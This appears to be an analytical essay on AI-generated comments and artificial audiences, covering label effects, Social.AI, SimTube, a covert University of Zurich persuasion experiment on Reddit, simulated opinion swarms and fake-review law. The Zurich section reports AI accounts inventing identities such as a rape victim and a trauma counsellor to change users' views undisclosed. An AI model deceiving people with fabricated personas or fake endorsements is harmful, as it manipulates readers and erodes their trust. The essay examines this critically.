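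The effect of a comment under an answer depends mostly on what the reader thinks of the commenter. Xu and Lombard describe an experiment by Walther and colleagues in which the effect of comments under anti-marijuana videos depended on how much readers identified with the commenters. Readers have little basis for identifying with a patient they know is invented.

But these effects depend on readers using the label. If they respond mindlessly, or mistake a familiar view for a popular one, the loss will be smaller than in the table, particularly among readers in a hurry.

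An experiment could settle this by showing people an AI answer with either endorsements or arguments beneath it, all written by the same model, with half of each labelled as AI-written. If readers treat comments as evidence, the label should greatly weaken the endorsements and barely affect the arguments. If it affects both equally, readers are probably responding to the word "AI" rather than to what it implies about the comment.

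Labels might also weaken praise more than criticism. The doubtful comment, "I thought tetanus was every five years?", gives the reader a specific alternative to look up, so it keeps much of its value whoever wrote it, while the four favourable comments do not. An honest label could therefore leave a reader less sure of the vaccine answer than if the page had shown no comments.

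## Artificial audiences in products

On the app Social.AI, AI agents run every account except the user's own, and this is disclosed to users. Users choose the kinds of followers they want, such as supporters, haters or pessimists, and many agents reply as soon as a user posts. Users can spend days surrounded by these artificial comments, whereas experiments on AI labels usually show people one for a few minutes. However, the agents comment on what users write, not on an AI system's answers.

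### A social network without people

In *When Nobody Around Is Real*, Yu, Wu and Lan (2026) studied the app using 883 public comments about it and diaries by 20 people. The comments came from social media, app reviews and news sites. The diary writers, most of them aged 18 to 24, had not used the app before and tried it for seven days.

The public comments mentioned risks 238 times and social support only 36 times. The most common fear, with 86 mentions, was that bots would drown out people online. Another 72 comments called the companionship an illusion. Some people worried that advertisers would pay for the agents to mention products, turning a friendly audience into a source of fake endorsements. Many of these commenters may never have opened the app, so their remarks are better evidence of its reputation than of what it is like to use.

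The diaries are better evidence of what using it was like. The table counts mentions, not people, so one annoyed participant could add several.

| What participants reported | Mentions in diaries |
|---|---|
| Feeling supported | 24 |
| Useful or thought-provoking replies | 20 |
| Feeling popular | 17 |
| A range of perspectives | 14 |
| Replies that were too alike | 80 |
| Shallow emotional connection | 41 |
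| Tiredness from too many replies | 13 |
| Social pressure | 7 |
| Guilt or unease about the agents | 7 |

At first, instant replies made some participants feel less alone, and one felt like a celebrity. The illusion ended when they noticed the replies all arrived at once and repeated the same sentences. Choosing different types of follower didn't help much, because even agents set up as critics tended to agree with the user. One participant said this took away his desire to communicate. Another wrote on the fifth day that he felt "lonelier than without using" the app.

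A few participants felt obliged to the agents even though they knew the agents were artificial. The agents kept asking for news about earlier posts, and one woman took this as pressure to think of something worth posting. Yu and colleagues see such reactions as support for CASA, and they do resemble a mindless response. But nobody in the study had human followers for comparison, and the daily diary form included a question about emotional reactions, which may have encouraged people to look for them.

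The fading enthusiasm fits Heyselaar's theory that social responses depend on novelty. It fits the inference account equally well, since anyone who reads fifty similar replies learns to expect little from the next one. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need a version of the app whose agents kept giving varied replies all week.

None of this shows whether the replies changed what participants believed. One person planned to look up a restaurant that an agent had recommended, and another started thinking about job satisfaction after agents raised it. A single chatbot could have supplied the useful content in both cases. Yu and colleagues didn't test whether a crowd of approving agents made users more confident that an idea was right.

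### A concert crowd

*Does Persona Make LLMs K-pop Fans?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed solely to make viewers feel accompanied. Eleven K-pop fans watched a four-minute performance by the group LOONA beside a live chat filled with reactions from ten AI agents. Each participant saw two versions of the chat. In one, every agent had its own age, home town, favourite singer and chatting style. In the other, the agents had only first names and shared instructions.

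Without personas, the agents all posted at nearly the maximum rate and sometimes copied one another word for word. In one session, all ten wrote "orbits assemble", an example from their instructions that refers to the group's fans. Personas made the chat much more varied, and participants rated it more natural (5.45 versus 4.00 on a seven-point scale). But participants felt no closer to the audience and no more engaged. Naturalness was the only one of ten measures to show a statistically significant difference, and it barely did, so even that difference could be due to chance.

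In interviews, eight of the 11 participants said they hadn't clearly noticed distinct personalities. They paid attention to the chat's mood and what it was reacting to. Ten joined in, and six felt as if they were watching with other people. Several reported this feeling in both versions, which suggests a crude crowd may be enough to create it. No LOONA fans took part, and they might have cared more about who was speaking.

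Participants didn't complete the questionnaire after watching without a chat, so the pilot can't show how much the agents added. It also didn't measure belief, and a concert contains few claims for viewers to believe. If readers treat the vaccine comments the way participants treated the chat, they might notice that the mood is favourable without taking in the remark about the pharmacist, in which case giving each invented patient a detailed biography would be wasted effort.

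### A test audience for video makers

An older system, *SimTube* (Hung, Lin and colleagues, 2024), showed artificial comments only to the video maker, as advice. The maker uploaded an unreleased video, and AI models summarized its images and speech. The system then picked the 30 most relevant personas from more than 8,000 and wrote comments from their points of view, each with a random name and icon.

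Twenty-five paid raters compared the artificial comments with popular real ones under eight YouTube videos. On seven-point scales, the artificial comments scored 5.29 for believability and 5.21 for helpfulness, while the real ones scored 4.40 and 4.19. Believability measures how credible the comment itself seemed, not whether it changed anyone's mind about the video.

The artificial comments were also more than twice as long as the real ones. Length probably doesn't explain their believability, because a version without personas produced comments slightly shorter than the real ones and still scored 5.18. Length may explain part of their helpfulness, on which the shorter version scored 4.72. Popular YouTube comments are often jokes, so they are easy to outscore on helpfulness.

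Eight experienced video makers then tried the system and mostly liked it. One, who reviewed a budget airline, got the idea for a follow-up video by questioning an artificial commenter. Another, who had more than 460,000 subscribers, saw the comments as a supplement but still preferred human feedback because humans were his audience. A machine's suggestions can be useful even if its praise isn't, and the same distinction applies to labelled arguments and endorsements.

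### AI comments on ordinary platforms

Social.AI's users know they are among bots, but people on ordinary platforms often don't know when they are. Yu and colleagues cite an estimate that bots generate about a fifth of social media conversation about global events. In the best-documented recent case, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written comments on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView as an experiment between November 2024 and March 2025. People on the forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, and someone whose view shifts can award the commenter a "delta".

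The forum requires top-level replies to challenge the original post, so the AI comments argued directly against a human's view. Nobody was reading them as an audience's reaction to an AI answer.

The team's summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of comment. Generic comments drew only on the post. Personalised comments also used the post author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their posting history. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. In each case the system wrote 16 drafts, and a model chose the best one to post.

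| Kind of comment | Share that earned a delta | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18.0% | 13 to 25% |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12 to 23% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9.0% | 5 to 14% |
| Human | 2.7% | 2 to 3% |

All three kinds of AI comment did far better than the average human comment, and personalisation made no clear difference. The generic and personalised comments would have ranked above about 96 to 98 percent of experts, defined as users who had already earned many deltas.

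The exact size of the advantage is uncertain. The team commented on 1,061 posts but excluded more than half because they had been deleted, and the remaining posts may have been unusual. The Decoder reports 1,783 AI comments and 137 deltas overall, or 7.7 percent. That is still nearly three times the human rate, although the two rates are based on different ways of counting comments. Users also award deltas publicly, in a community that admires open-mindedness, so some may reflect compliance. Nobody checked whether the new views lasted.

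The comments often relied on invented identities and experiences. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. In *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43 percent claimed an identity for the writer and 65 percent appealed to personal experience. "Same as my pharmacist told me" also appeals to invented personal experience, on a smaller scale. The percentages don't measure how much these claims contributed to the deltas.

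The team reports that no forum users said they suspected an AI had written its comments. The moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. They filed a complaint, and the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The researchers decided not to publish their results, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Sarah Gilbert, research director at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't arguing with bots.

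An openly artificial account got a more mixed reception on YouTube. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes an AI agent that checked claims in videos about diet culture and the "manosphere", a set of online communities centred on men's grievances, and then argued in the comments. Its profile identified it as an AI. Some comments got likes and replies that agreed with them, and others got no response. One user replied only "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis. YouTube removed many of the first comments, perhaps because they contained links or disclosed that they came from a bot. This too was direct argument, and the study had no comparison group and did not measure belief.

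### Simulated populations

Some researchers avoid these difficulties by simulating the people as well. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated discussions among 200 AI agents, each with a profile based on a real Reddit user. The researchers then added 80 agents that argued against the majority. After 50 rounds, 35.2 percent of the simulated users opposed capitalism, compared with 2.0 percent in a run without the extra agents. On feminism, opposition rose only from zero to 0.5 percent.

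The paper measures the stance that one language model assigns to another model's posts. It calls these changes shifts in "human beliefs", though no human took part. A person who posts nothing clear about Brexit may still have a firm opinion, but the simulation can only record that the stance couldn't be inferred.

He and colleagues checked their agents against real data and found that the profiles helped the agents reproduce the users' starting positions and how those positions had drifted over time. But that drift took place in ordinary Reddit discussions, without 80 coordinated agents pushing the other way. A model can imitate how someone usually posts and still respond to pressure quite differently from that person. The only way to check is to put people under the same pressure, which is the experiment the simulation was supposed to replace.

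The explanation for the differences between topics is also doubtful. He and colleagues suggest that opinions on capitalism were easy to shift because agreement was weak. But in the runs without extra agents, capitalism ended with the largest majority of the four topics, at 89.4 percent.

Different simulations can also give opposite answers. In this one, five or 20 persuading agents had no detectable effect on opinions about abortion, but 40 or more did. In a test by Boots, AI agents treated an unsupported claim as verified 78.3 percent of the time when several publishers repeated it and 75.0 percent when only one did, which was not a reliable difference. If these agents stood in for readers, the first result would suggest that five comments might do much more than one, and the second would suggest the opposite. Boots makes no such claim about readers, and warns that testing agents with social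 cues doesn't imply that they experience human trust. Simulations can suggest what to test, such as whether influence lasts after the bots leave, but researchers still need to test it on people.

### The rules on invented audiences

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, published a rule on fake reviews in the Federal Register (2024) that took effect in October 2024. Section 465.2 covers fake or false consumer reviews and testimonials. According to the FTC's questions and answers, people in the business of creating such reviews can be liable, and so can advertising agencies that write them.

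Section 465.8 bans selling, distributing or buying fake signs of social media influence. These include likes, shares and comments, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *What the FTC's Final Rule Means for Fake Indicators*. The ban applies when the person knew or should have known that the signs were fake and when the signs could misrepresent someone's influence for a commercial purpose.

A company that invented satisfied patients to promote its vaccine answers would come close to violating section 465.2, though a remark about tetanus boosters may not count as a review of a product or service. Comments clearly labeled as AI-generated don't pretend that a customer exists, so the section on fake reviews probably doesn't cover them. The rule also limits selective displays of reviews. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) says a business can't present the reviews on its site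 as all or most of those it received if it left some out for being negative.

Enforcement began slowly, with the FTC sending its first ten warning letters on 22 December 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. A later complaint against Premium Home Service sought civil penalties, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*.

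At the end of 2025, the FTC cancelled its 2024 settlement with Rytr, whose software could write detailed customer reviews from very little input (DLA Piper, 2025). According to Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026), the FTC did so because the tool had honest uses, such as drafting a review for a customer to edit, and because there was no evidence that anyone had posted the false reviews or that Rytr knew customers would misuse the tool. On that reasoning, a company that posts invented comments runs a greater legal risk than the company whose model wrote them.

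Jaidka and Ahmed note that the European Union's AI Act bans systems that use purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour and impair informed decisions. Article 50 of the Act also requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and to mark AI-generated text in a form that machines can detect. Those who publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose its origin, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Vaccine comments could fall under this disclosure rule, but the exception might let a company publish them without a visible label if an employee had approved them.

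Developers also set their own rules. Jaidka and Ahmed report that OpenAI's usage policies restrict false online engagement and require disclosure when people are dealing with an automated system. Under Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning. This rule covers Claude's own attempts to persuade, whereas writing fake patients for a customer raises the question of what harm Claude may help others do.

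Most of these rules are about whether people know a machine is involved. Jaidka and Ahmed argue that disclosure isn't enough and propose audits of how AI systems make themselves seem credible. For the vaccine page, an auditor could check whether the company had asked for praise and whether the five comments came from five separate judgements or one.
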